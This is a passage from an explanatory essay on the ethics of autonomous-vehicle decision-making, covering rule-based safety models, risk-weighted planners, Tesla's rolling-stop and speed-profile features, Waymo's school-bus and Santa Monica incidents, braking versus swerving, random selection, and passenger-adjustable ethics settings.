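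The formula also assumes that the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that this can be wrong if the rear car can brake harder than the front one. If the rear car in the example above could brake at 9 m/s² and the front one at 6 m/s², the formula would give a safe gap of 4.25 metres. But the cars would be closest while both were still moving, and the rear car would need a gap of 4.5 metres to avoid hitting the front one.

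Responsibility-Sensitive Safety identifies dangerous manoeuvres, but it does not compare the cyclist's risk with the occupant's. It focuses on who would be at fault in a crash. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that a car guided only by responsibility might put avoiding blame ahead of preventing crashes. Its fifth rule reduces this danger by requiring the car to avoid even a crash that someone else would have caused, but the rule does not help if every way of avoiding that crash would cause another one.

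### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank rules by importance. Each rule measures how badly a path breaks it. A speed-limit rule, for example, might measure how long the car exceeds the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. No improvement on a lower-ranked rule can make up for breaking a higher-ranked one more badly.

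The order in which driving software ranks its rules can decide how a car passes an obstacle. If keeping clear of obstacles ranks above staying in lane, the car crosses the line to leave more room, but with the reverse order it stays in lane and passes close. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the main priorities after public discussion and let developers settle the rest.

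With a strict ranking, designers don't have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given risk, but the ranking implies an extreme answer. If the cyclist's risk always ranked above delay, the car might follow a cyclist for miles to avoid the slightest extra danger. Designers can prevent this with a threshold, such as a minimum passing distance beyond which the rule is satisfied, but they still have to weigh risk against delay to choose it. Censi and colleagues also allow designers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a ranking can still contain explicit weights.

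In one example, the car gives avoiding collisions that would be its own fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause. It therefore hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That seems reasonable, but under the same ranking the car would also accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a minor one that would be its own fault. To prevent this, designers would have to rank some measure of injury above fault.

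### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich cost terms to train driving software called EthicAR by reinforcement learning. The software learned by trial and error to earn points for good driving, whereas some other systems learn by imitating human drivers. The researchers set a limit on the software's expected total risk cost and increased the penalty for risk whenever the software exceeded that limit during training, rather than simply subtracting risk from the points.

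EthicAR was trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.071 when the risk cost used in training covered everyone, 0.099 when it covered only the car's occupants, and 0.398 when there was no separate risk cost. The occupants' own risk was also lowest when the cost covered everyone. But the results varied widely between scenarios, and with the loosest limit the occupants were slightly safer when the cost covered only them.

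In one test, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while the versions without some of its components tried to overtake. Li and Okhrin gave the software the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random error added. A real car would have to predict those movements, and its predictions would be less reliable.

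Li and Okhrin describe their risk cost as treating all road users equally, but the points for ordinary driving did not treat them equally. The software lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, and gained 25 for reaching its destination. An engineer can read these numbers before training, but has to test the trained network in many situations to find out how it will weigh one person's risk against another's.

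In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that planning software should also consider what other road users can see and predict. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car may estimate a low risk because its sensors track the other vehicle precisely. The risk is higher from the other driver's viewpoint because that driver has had little chance to anticipate the manoeuvre.

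Their planner estimates both risks and minimises the average. In 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merges and motorway driving, it increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, compared with a planner that considered only the car's viewpoint. A planner that considered only the other road users' viewpoints had the worst overall results, because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently protecting others any better.

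The averaged planner did not always drive more cautiously. When other drivers could predict the car well, it sometimes accelerated into a gap it would otherwise have avoided. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, medium or high, because models of what other road users expect are still early. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so the study could not test whether surprised drivers would have crashed more often.

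They criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences between road users in both uncertainty and the severity of a collision. They are right about uncertainty, since the planner uses only the car's own predictions. They seem mistaken about severity, because the Munich harm model assigns a cyclist and a car very different harms from the same collision.

### What companies use

Censi and colleagues, who worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, wrote that its cars followed ranked rules. They added in a footnote that the description may not represent the company's current or future products, and that the examples only illustrate its approach. This is good evidence that a company has used an explicit ranking in its development work, but it does not show which ranking it used, or whether any car on sale has used one.

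The Munich planner had run only in simulation when TUM announced it in February 2023, though the university planned to test it on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR. Neither case shows whether today's driverless taxis use explicit weights for different people's risks, and a company could use such weights without publishing them.

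## Speed, caution and rule-breaking in ordinary traffic

Companies rarely publish how their cars weigh one person's risk against another's, but anyone on the street can see how fast the cars go, when they yield and whether they obey the signs. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that these routine choices raise the hard moral questions about self-driving cars. In an article for the general public, he wrote that extreme situations "are a distraction". Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that the discussion has mostly been about how to program cars for accidents.

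### The argument from mundane situations

Himmelreich's examples include a crosswalk with poor visibility, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a busy junction. A human driver told to "slow down near the crosswalk" knows roughly what to do, but a programmer has to specify how much the car should slow down. The right amount depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely somebody is to step out in that street at that hour.

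The other difficulty is scale. Someone who approaches ten crosswalks a day for 50 years does so about 180,000 times. If their driving style adds a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting someone each time, it will almost certainly never hurt anybody. A fleet that approaches ten million crosswalks a day in the same style would hit three or four extra people a year. Choosing the fleet's driving style is therefore effectively a public policy decision, with effects beyond safety. Slowing down more at crosswalks protects pedestrians but delays traffic, and frequent braking and acceleration add noise and emissions.

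The law can also influence these choices in unintended ways. American courts base compensation partly on the income a victim's family has lost. A company that tuned its cars to keep expected payouts constant would have them drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, even if nobody at the company thought rich people's lives mattered more.

Himmelreich also doubts that real cars will face many true dilemmas, because the collision must be unavoidable while the car still has enough control to choose whom to hit. At high speed the car may not have time to steer. At low speed it may, but a passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, while a pedestrian might not survive being hit. This second point is less convincing, because choosing between one person's broken arm and another's death is still choosing whom to harm. Rare cases also add up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the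 AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites Samuel Schwartz's point that people drive perhaps 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would still happen about 1,000 times a year.

A better defence of dilemma cases is that they isolate principles. At a real crosswalk, the number of people in danger, the size of the danger, the delay and who is at fault all vary together. A dilemma can vary one of these and hold everything else fixed. Geisslinger's survey did much the same by holding total risk constant and varying how evenly two imaginary people shared it.

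A principle that people derive from cases where someone is certain to die may not tell them what to do about small risks. Suppose someone concludes from such cases that a car must never kill a bystander to save its passenger. They can't extend this to a ban on putting bystanders at any risk for the passenger's sake, because that would rule out driving altogether. They would still need to decide how much risk to allow.

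### How a car learns from human drivers

Engineers can write rules for speed and yielding by hand, or they can use imitation learning, which trains a model on recordings of human driving. Each example pairs the car's sensor data with what the driver did over the next few seconds. The model predicts the driver's action from the sensor data, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the prediction more accurate. After enough examples, the model can predict what a driver would do on a road that was not in the recordings, and the car then takes that action.

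If a car trained only by imitation drifts slightly out of position, it gets into situations that competent drivers mostly avoid, so the recordings it learned from contain few examples of how to recover. They also contain few crashes. Engineers can therefore add a stage of trial-and-error training, in which the system earns points for how it drives. Li and Okhrin used this method for EthicAR.

Value judgements enter at each stage, beginning when engineers choose whose driving to record. Drivers yield to pedestrians more often in some cities than in others, and researchers have found that yielding also varies with the pedestrian's age and race. A model that predicts drivers accurately will tend to learn these habits, just as the St George's admissions program learned the habits of the admissions panel.

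Next, the engineers decide which recordings to keep as examples of how to drive. Most would probably delete those of drunk drivers. It is less obvious whether to keep a recording of a driver who crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room, or one who keeps up with traffic at 5 mph over the limit.

They also have to decide how to turn a prediction into an action. Suppose 60 out of 100 recorded drivers stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a certain kind of crosswalk. A car that always takes the most common action will stop every time, while one that stops as often as the drivers did will stop 60 percent of the time. If only 40 of the drivers had stopped, the first car would never stop there.

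The points in the later training matter just as much. Suppose the model gains one point for each second it saves, and rolling through a stop sign saves two seconds but adds a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. The model will learn to roll through unless the penalty for hitting someone is more than two million points. An engineer who sets the penalty at one million because it sounds enormous has in effect decided to allow rolling stops.

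### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

In October 2020 Tesla deliberately gave some customers a version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla described the feature in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Full Self-Driving requires a person to supervise it, so it is not an automated driving system in the full sense, but it does choose the car's speed.

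NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions under which the car would go through a junction without stopping completely. The driver had to have enabled the feature, the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to have good enough visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

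Tesla's rolling-stop feature explicitly encoded a judgement that many human drivers make, that a full stop is pointless when nobody is around. The conditions for using it were fairly cautious, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. But the car could respond only to people it had detected. A full stop is most useful when a driver has missed somebody, because it gives both of them another moment to notice, and the feature removed that protection in those cases. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature.

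Because Tesla had written the permission as a separate feature, regulators could discuss its exact limits and the company could switch it off. But a year later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles because the software could, among other faults, fail to stop completely or drive straight on from a turn-only lane, and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

Tesla later gave drivers more choice over how assertively the car drives. Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles. "Sloth", the default, stays under the speed limit. "Chill" keeps to slower lanes, "Standard" matches the flow of traffic, "Hurry" drives faster and changes lanes more often, and "Mad Max" is faster still, with even more lane changes. Another version of the page instead describes a setting that let drivers choose the percentage by which the car could exceed the limit.

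With the newer profiles, the driver chooses a style and the software works out the speed. According to release notes quoted by The Autopian, the speed depends on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. Tessie's copy of the notes, *Version 2025.32.8.20*, adds that a more assertive profile has a higher top speed and that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed at all times.

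Himmelreich asked whether passengers who are late for a meeting should be able to override a car's safety settings. The objection is that the person in a hurry gets all the time saved, while other people bear some of the extra danger. A car that drives much more slowly than everyone else can also cause trouble, which is a reasonable argument for matching the traffic. But that argument supports the Standard profile, not the two faster ones.

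In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max profile after some drivers reported that it could exceed posted speed limits. According to Carrier Management (2025), the agency said that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Tesla, however, still decides how the profile drives. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million vehicles.

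### Waymo's cars and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, attributes this to a design meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A waiting car could calculate that it might be in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

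Each rule is sensible alone, and together they had not caused this problem until Waymo released a software version in August 2025 that changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes wrongly classed the car as blocking the bus, and the rule about keeping out of the way took precedence. An engineer could easily make such a change without thinking of it as a decision about children's safety.

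Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. By November 17 it had updated all the affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus. The new order of priorities resembles the ranked rules of Censi and colleagues.

It did not stop the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes a case from Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

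Human review failed here because the reviewer got a plain fact wrong. Once the car had the wrong answer, the ranking of the rules made no difference. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, so software that learned from that morning's traffic would have learned to ignore the stop arm.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's remedy had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School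 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but police don't see every violation. Nobody can tell from these figures whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more or less often than human drivers do, because the figures don't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

### The crash near a Santa Monica school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between two of them. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph with nobody inside. It braked but hit her with the right side of its front. She had minor injuries and walked to the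 kerb.

After one of its cars hit a girl, Waymo said the car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Education Week, 2026). Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Wessling, 2026).

If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted very well. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253, while slowing to 14 reduces it by only 93. The Waymo car would therefore have braked over nearly three times the distance needed to slow to 14 mph. With hard braking of 7 m/s², the difference is about 2.3 metres, which a car at 17 mph covers in 0.3 seconds.

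Waymo's comparison gives the human driver the same starting speed, however, so it doesn't test whether 17 mph was sensible, though the same arithmetic can be used to do so. A car that started braking at 15 mph, at the same place and just as hard, would have stopped before reaching the girl. It would have had to reduce the square of its speed by only 225, and the Waymo car reduced it by 253.

A slower car would also have arrived a little later, so the encounter might have gone differently in other ways. But 15 mph is a reasonable speed to compare, because the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. The car was travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* includes a defence of Waymo from a University of San Francisco researcher,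 who points out that its cars keep to the limit and many human drivers don't. But a careful driver who could see children and a line of waiting cars might have stayed at 15 mph longer than the signs required.

The investigators are examining this choice as well as the braking. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to speed limits. The published facts don't establish how fast it was going in the 15 mph zone. It could have obeyed that limit and then sped up gently over the last 40 feet.

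Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that investigators concluded the car had not behaved recklessly. The NTSB's own account contains no such conclusion. In it, the board describes its findings as preliminary and says it is still determining the probable cause. Neither agency appears to have published a final conclusion since. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes doesn't show whether the car behaved recklessly either, because a fleet may be much safer than human drivers on average and still drive too fast outside schools.

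### Asking about everyday driving

Researchers have begun to ask people about choices like these rather than about unavoidable deaths. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, then showed a video in which a self-driving car taking someone to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty for now, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and there is no safe place to pass in sight.

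The researchers sorted the specialists' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, legality, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. The specialists consistently put safety first in the cyclist case, but were flexible about the traffic rules. One remarked that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move. Another warned that needless stops and excessive yielding would disrupt traffic. Some of their advice could conflict. One specialist wanted cars to adapt to local driving habits, while another wanted them to obey the law where local habits were unsafe. Engineers who train a car on recordings of local driving have to choose between the two approaches.

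Suryana and colleagues propose that cars should put safety first and break a traffic rule only within limits, with a good justification, when strict obedience would undermine important values. Crossing a lane marking to give a cyclist more room could qualify. Tesla's rolling stops also had limits, but saving a couple of seconds is a much weaker justification. The proposal gives designers a sensible order of priorities, but they would still have to decide how long the car should wait behind the cyclist before crossing. The specialists consulted for the study came from the researchers' professional networks and referrals, so their agreement may not reflect what cyclists or other drivers would accept.

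A project at North Carolina State University aims to collect judgements from a much larger group. *NCSU researchers ditch ‘trolley problem’ to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes seven everyday driving scenarios that Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and Sean Brantley built in virtual reality. In one, a parent is trying to get a child to school on time. The parent is either caring or abusive, brakes at a yellow light or runs a red one, and either arrives safely or causes an accident. Combining these gives eight versions of each scenario. Participants see one version of each and rate the driver's morality from 1 to 10.

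By December 2023 the team had only done pilot tests, and planned to recruit thousands of people. The design should let them separate the effects of the driver's character, the action and the outcome on people's judgements. For example, they can find the effect of running the light by comparing the average rating of the four versions in which the parent runs it with that of the other four.

Only part of this would help an engineer. A car has no character comparable to a parent's. It must also choose before anyone knows the outcome, so if people judge running a red light much more harshly when it ends in an accident, the engineer can't turn that difference into a rule for the car. The effect of the action itself on people's judgements is more useful, but a rating out of ten still doesn't show how much danger people would accept to save a minute.

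## Designs meant to keep moral judgement out of the software

Designers could give an autonomous car no rule for choosing between people. Bracanović defends this approach in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, although he concedes that a compulsory rule to save the greatest number would prevent more deaths. He compares such a rule to killing a healthy hospital visitor whose organs would save five patients. Most utilitarians reject that killing because it would make people afraid of hospitals, and Bracanović expects the rule to make people afraid of streets, where any car might sacrifice them for a larger group.

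The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people already cross roads knowing that a careless driver may kill them, and the compulsory rule would reduce that danger. Bracanović accepts that the rule's effect on people's fears is an empirical question and doesn't try to answer it. He also doesn't say what the car should do instead. When a child runs into the road, a car with no rule for choosing between people still needs a rule for braking and steering. It could brake in its lane every time, pick at random, follow its owner's preference or leave the decision to a human reviewer.

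### Braking in lane

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that when a well-maintained self-driving car will hit something whether or not it swerves, it should brake as hard as it can in a straight line. The argument covers cases where neither of the things the car might hit is another vehicle.

The argument starts from the tyres. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, and it can take only so much force before it slides. Braking and steering both use this grip, so a car that swerves must brake less hard or risk a skid. Gao, Gordon and Lidberg, in *Optimal control of brakes and steering for autonomous collision avoidance*, use a common simplification of the limit:

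braking² + steering² ≤ total grip²

If steering takes 60 percent of the grip, 80 percent is left for braking, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and its tyres can provide 7.84 m/s² of acceleration in total. Full braking stops it in 12.5 metres. With 60 percent of the grip used for steering, stopping takes 15.6 metres. If the car meets an obstacle after 8 metres whether or not it steers, it hits at 8.4 m/s if it only brakes and at 9.8 m/s if it also steers. The second collision has about 36 percent more energy.

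A swerving car may also spin and hit something with its side, which protects the occupants less well than its front. Davnall cites a driver's risk of death as 3 percent in a frontal impact at 30 mph and 25 percent in a side impact at the same speed. A sudden swerve is also harder for other people to predict. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement just as the car turns that way.

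To justify these dangers, the car would need to determine that hitting the people ahead would be much worse than hitting someone else. Davnall thinks it rarely could. Its sensors can't detect whether a pedestrian is drunk, and they may miss someone standing behind another person. Even a correct count might mislead, since braking into several sturdy young adults could do less harm than swerving into a frail old man. Constantly collecting personal data about everyone nearby would give the car more information, but it would be a massive invasion of privacy.

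Braking in lane avoids ranking people by age, status or number, but it still determines who gets hit, namely whoever is in front of the car. Davnall doesn't claim to have avoided moral judgement, and rejects the idea that we can settle the moral question first and leave risk to the technicians. A city considering whether to build a stadium, for example, has to decide how much to spend on protecting the builders, which is a moral question about risk. Davnall's own rule depends on the judgements that a car should create as little risk as possible and that a drunk or a criminal has the same right to life as anyone else.

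Hölzer also wants braking to be the default, partly for a moral reason. A dilemma on the road would most likely arise because somebody had broken the law, and Hölzer finds it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1 percent of participants preferred to spare people who had followed the rules, even though they could choose equal treatment. But braking protects law-abiding people only if they are not straight ahead. If a cyclist swerves illegally and the car has to brake towards a pedestrian on a crossing, the rule protects the person who broke the law.

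### When a swerve would avoid the crash

Davnall's central case assumes that the car will hit something whatever it does, but sometimes a swerve would avoid the collision. At 14 metres per second, a car that used all its grip for steering could move 2 metres sideways in about 0.71 seconds, while travelling 10 metres forward. Braking to a stop would take 12.5 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 11 metres ahead and then stands still, a car that only brakes will hit them at about 4.8 metres per second, or 17 km/h, while one that steers could miss them.

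Gentle steering also reduces braking less than one might expect. A car that uses 20 percent of its grip to steer keeps 98 percent for braking. Over the same 11 metres it would move about a metre sideways and slow to 5.2 metres per second instead of 4.8. If the pedestrian is near the edge of the car's path, a metre may be enough to miss them. These figures are for a car modelled as a point that can change direction instantly, so a real car would do somewhat worse.

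Steering has a bigger advantage over braking at high speed. Gao and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 52 metres to stop but only about 28 metres to move 3.8 metres sideways. But the car is still moving sideways when it passes the obstacle, and it drifts about another 3.8 metres before it can straighten up. Gao and colleagues assume nobody is in that space.

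Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, simulated a compact car with more realistic limits on how quickly it could brake and turn. Below 30 km/h, braking could avoid a stationary obstacle from a shorter distance than steering could. Above 60 km/h, steering generally needed less distance, and between those speeds the result depended on how far sideways the car had to move. In one test at 50 km/h, the car was on course to hit a pedestrian a quarter of the way across its front. It needed 11.3 metres to avoid them by steering and 13.2 metres by braking. When the pedestrian was running, steering failed at every speed, while braking worked up to 40 km/h.

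Davnall does consider one case in which a swerve might miss everyone, where an empty car on a straight road could turn onto a flat verge to avoid a pedestrian. Davnall replies that the car would first have to rule out a ditch, a hidden bump, or a surface that would make it skid into the pedestrian anyway. This is a good reason to stay off the verge, but a less convincing one to stay out of an empty adjacent lane, since the car's sensors have been monitoring that lane all along and its surface is probably much like that of the car's own lane. So "always brake in lane" is too strong a rule, at least on faster roads.

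Hölzer's weaker rule, which makes braking the default, works better in these cases. Hölzer wants it to apply until cars can reliably estimate the extra risk of a swerve. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping already permit an evasive manoeuvre if it is at least as safe as braking and further conditions are met.

But if the car may swerve when it is safe, the designer has to decide what counts as safe, and for whom. Suppose braking would leave a pedestrian with a 5 percent chance of serious injury, while swerving would remove that risk but give a cyclist in the next lane a 1 percent chance. A designer who wants the least total risk will have the car swerve, while one who thinks a car should never endanger someone who was safe will have it brake. Always braking also involves this choice, but the choice is harder to notice because it is the same every time.

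Other vehicles make the rule harder to apply. Davnall gives the example of a tarpaulin that blows into the road while a heavy lorry is following too closely. Braking fully to avoid the tarpaulin could cause a serious crash. If the software may brake less hard for a tarpaulin, somebody has to decide which objects the car may hit and how small the estimated chance of someone being underneath must be. Davnall suspects that it is safer to brake for everything, but admits that this case has no easy answer.

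### The claim that cars will never choose who dies

David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, goes further than Davnall. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, published by the French motoring site Caradisiac in August 2026, reports that he calls the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident. The site adds a sceptical "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

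Manufacturers make a similar but more cautious claim. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that they would describe their work as programming cars to be safe rather than programming trolley problems. A car that slows down early and keeps its distance will face fewer emergencies. But even Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who set out to prove that their software would never cause a crash, accept that other drivers may hit the car whatever it does.

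Waymo's record also contradicts the claim that its cars can always prevent an accident. They crash much less often than human drivers, but they still crash, and one hit the girl who ran into the road in Santa Monica. Wilson (2025), in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, notes that Waymo has said it has a plan for when one of its cars kills someone, though Wilson would rather we planned for a world in which no car does. Defant (2026) defends the technology in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, but asks only whether driverless cars are safer than people, not whether they are perfect.

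None of these crashes shows a car choosing between victims. A car that can't stop in time may have nowhere else to go. So Twohig may be nearly right that no car will ever choose which of two people dies, even though he is wrong that every accident is preventable. But the pedestrian 11 metres ahead is a problem for his argument too, because a car that prevents every accident it can must sometimes swerve, and then judge how much danger the swerve may create for someone else. It can avoid that judgement only by always braking, but then it will have some collisions that it could have prevented by swerving.

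### Choosing at random

A designer who doesn't want to rank people could have the car choose at random. If two people are in equal danger and the car can save only one, neither has a better claim to be saved. A random choice gives each a 50% chance, while a fixed rule such as "turn left" would always sacrifice the person on the left. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) mentions random choice as one way for an impartial car to decide when equal numbers of people are in danger on each side.

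The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that we should toss a coin even between saving one person and saving five, since no single person loses more than their own life. A coin toss gives all six people the same chance of survival, but three die on average, compared with one if the car always saves the five. A lottery weighted by numbers, which gives the five a five-in-six chance, lowers the average to about 1.7 deaths. To pick one of these lotteries, the designer has to decide how much equal chances matter compared with the number of deaths.

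Unequal risks cause the same difficulty. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, a car that goes straight on has a 90 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, and a car that swerves has a 60 percent chance of killing each of three passers-by. Going straight on would kill 0.9 people on average and swerving 1.8, so a coin toss would kill 1.35. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the four would face a 22.5 percent chance of death if the car always went straight on, and about 34 percent if it tossed a coin. It is hard to see why they should want the coin toss. (A rule that protected whoever faced the highest risk would do even worse, because it would make the car swerve every time.)

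Lotteries make most sense when the dangers are almost equal, but Davnall's point about tyres suggests that the dangers seldom will be. A coin toss between braking straight ahead and swerving would make the car swerve half the time, leading to a faster, less controlled collision. A car that swerved at random would also be very hard for pedestrians to predict.

Someone also has to decide who is included in the random draw. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed so that their organs can save two or more patients. Bracanović uses this to argue that random selection isn't fair just because it is random. The healthy person was in no danger until the lottery included them. Similarly, when a car could brake towards people in the road, someone on the pavement is in danger only if the draw includes them. A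 designer may reasonably think that the draw should include only people already in danger, but that is a moral judgement, which random selection can't replace.

### Letting the owner decide

Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger decide. Their "ethical knob" has an altruistic setting, which sacrifices the passenger to save others, an egoistic setting, which does the reverse, and an impartial one, which minimises the number of deaths. Passengers could change the setting when circumstances changed, for instance when they had a child on board. Neither the manufacturer nor the state would then have to decide how much passengers should sacrifice for strangers.

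There is also a legal reason to let passengers set the knob. A driver who harms a stranger to save their own life can sometimes plead necessity, but a programmer who was never in danger may not be able to. If passengers choose the setting, the decision returns to the people in the car, and Contissa and colleagues think the defence could sometimes apply to them.

The proposed knob also has a continuous version, because real crashes involve probabilities. A passenger sets a weight x between 0 and 1 for their own life, and 1 − x is the weight for other people's. For each action, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by that person's probability of death, then chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, while going straight on has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. With x at 0.6, the passenger counts one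 and a half times as much as the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, going straight on would score 0.28 and the car would do that, whereas a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

At extreme settings, the results are hard to defend. If a passenger sets x at 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain rather than put the passenger at a 10 percent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal. They expect the law to limit how selfish a setting may be, manufacturers to be liable if they allow illegal settings, and insurers to charge passengers more for selfish settings.

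Even with the knob, the software still contains other people's judgements. Regulators would have to set the knob's range, and manufacturers would have to set its default. When the passenger isn't in danger, the knob has no effect, and the car follows a rule that Contissa and colleagues chose, which is to minimise deaths. Pedestrians don't have a knob. Tesla's speed profiles have a similar problem on a smaller scale.

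Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for one mandatory setting instead of personal ones. Bracanović quotes the rule they want: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, but everyone is worse off if all of them are. Suppose the selfish setting reduces a passenger's yearly risk of death by one in a million, but adds three in a million to the total risk of other people. Each passenger is safer with it, whatever anyone else does. But if everybody uses it, each person's risk falls by one in a million because of their own setting and rises by three in a million because of everyone else's, a net increase of two in a million. Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with a moral setting to switch once they realise that selfish people are taking advantage of them.

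There is some evidence that people would be selfish. In one poll that Bracanović cites, 64 percent said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Banning the knob might not be enough either, because manufacturers could compete to sell the car that best protects its passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine two companies whose cars each prevent 80 percent of deaths, leaving 20 where there would have been 100. The first company's cars would kill ten passengers and ten pedestrians, and the second's would kill two passengers and 18 pedestrians. Buyers would probably prefer the second company's cars.

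A mandatory setting could put people off safer cars, as participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys said it would. Bracanović also objects that the state would be taking life-and-death decisions away from individuals. But under personal settings, the passenger of the approaching car already makes those decisions for pedestrians. Gogoll and Müller have the better argument about who should choose the setting, but it doesn't settle what the setting should be. A law requiring every car to brake in its lane unless a swerve was clearly safe would also stop passengers from competing to be selfish, and it might deter fewer buyers than a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers.

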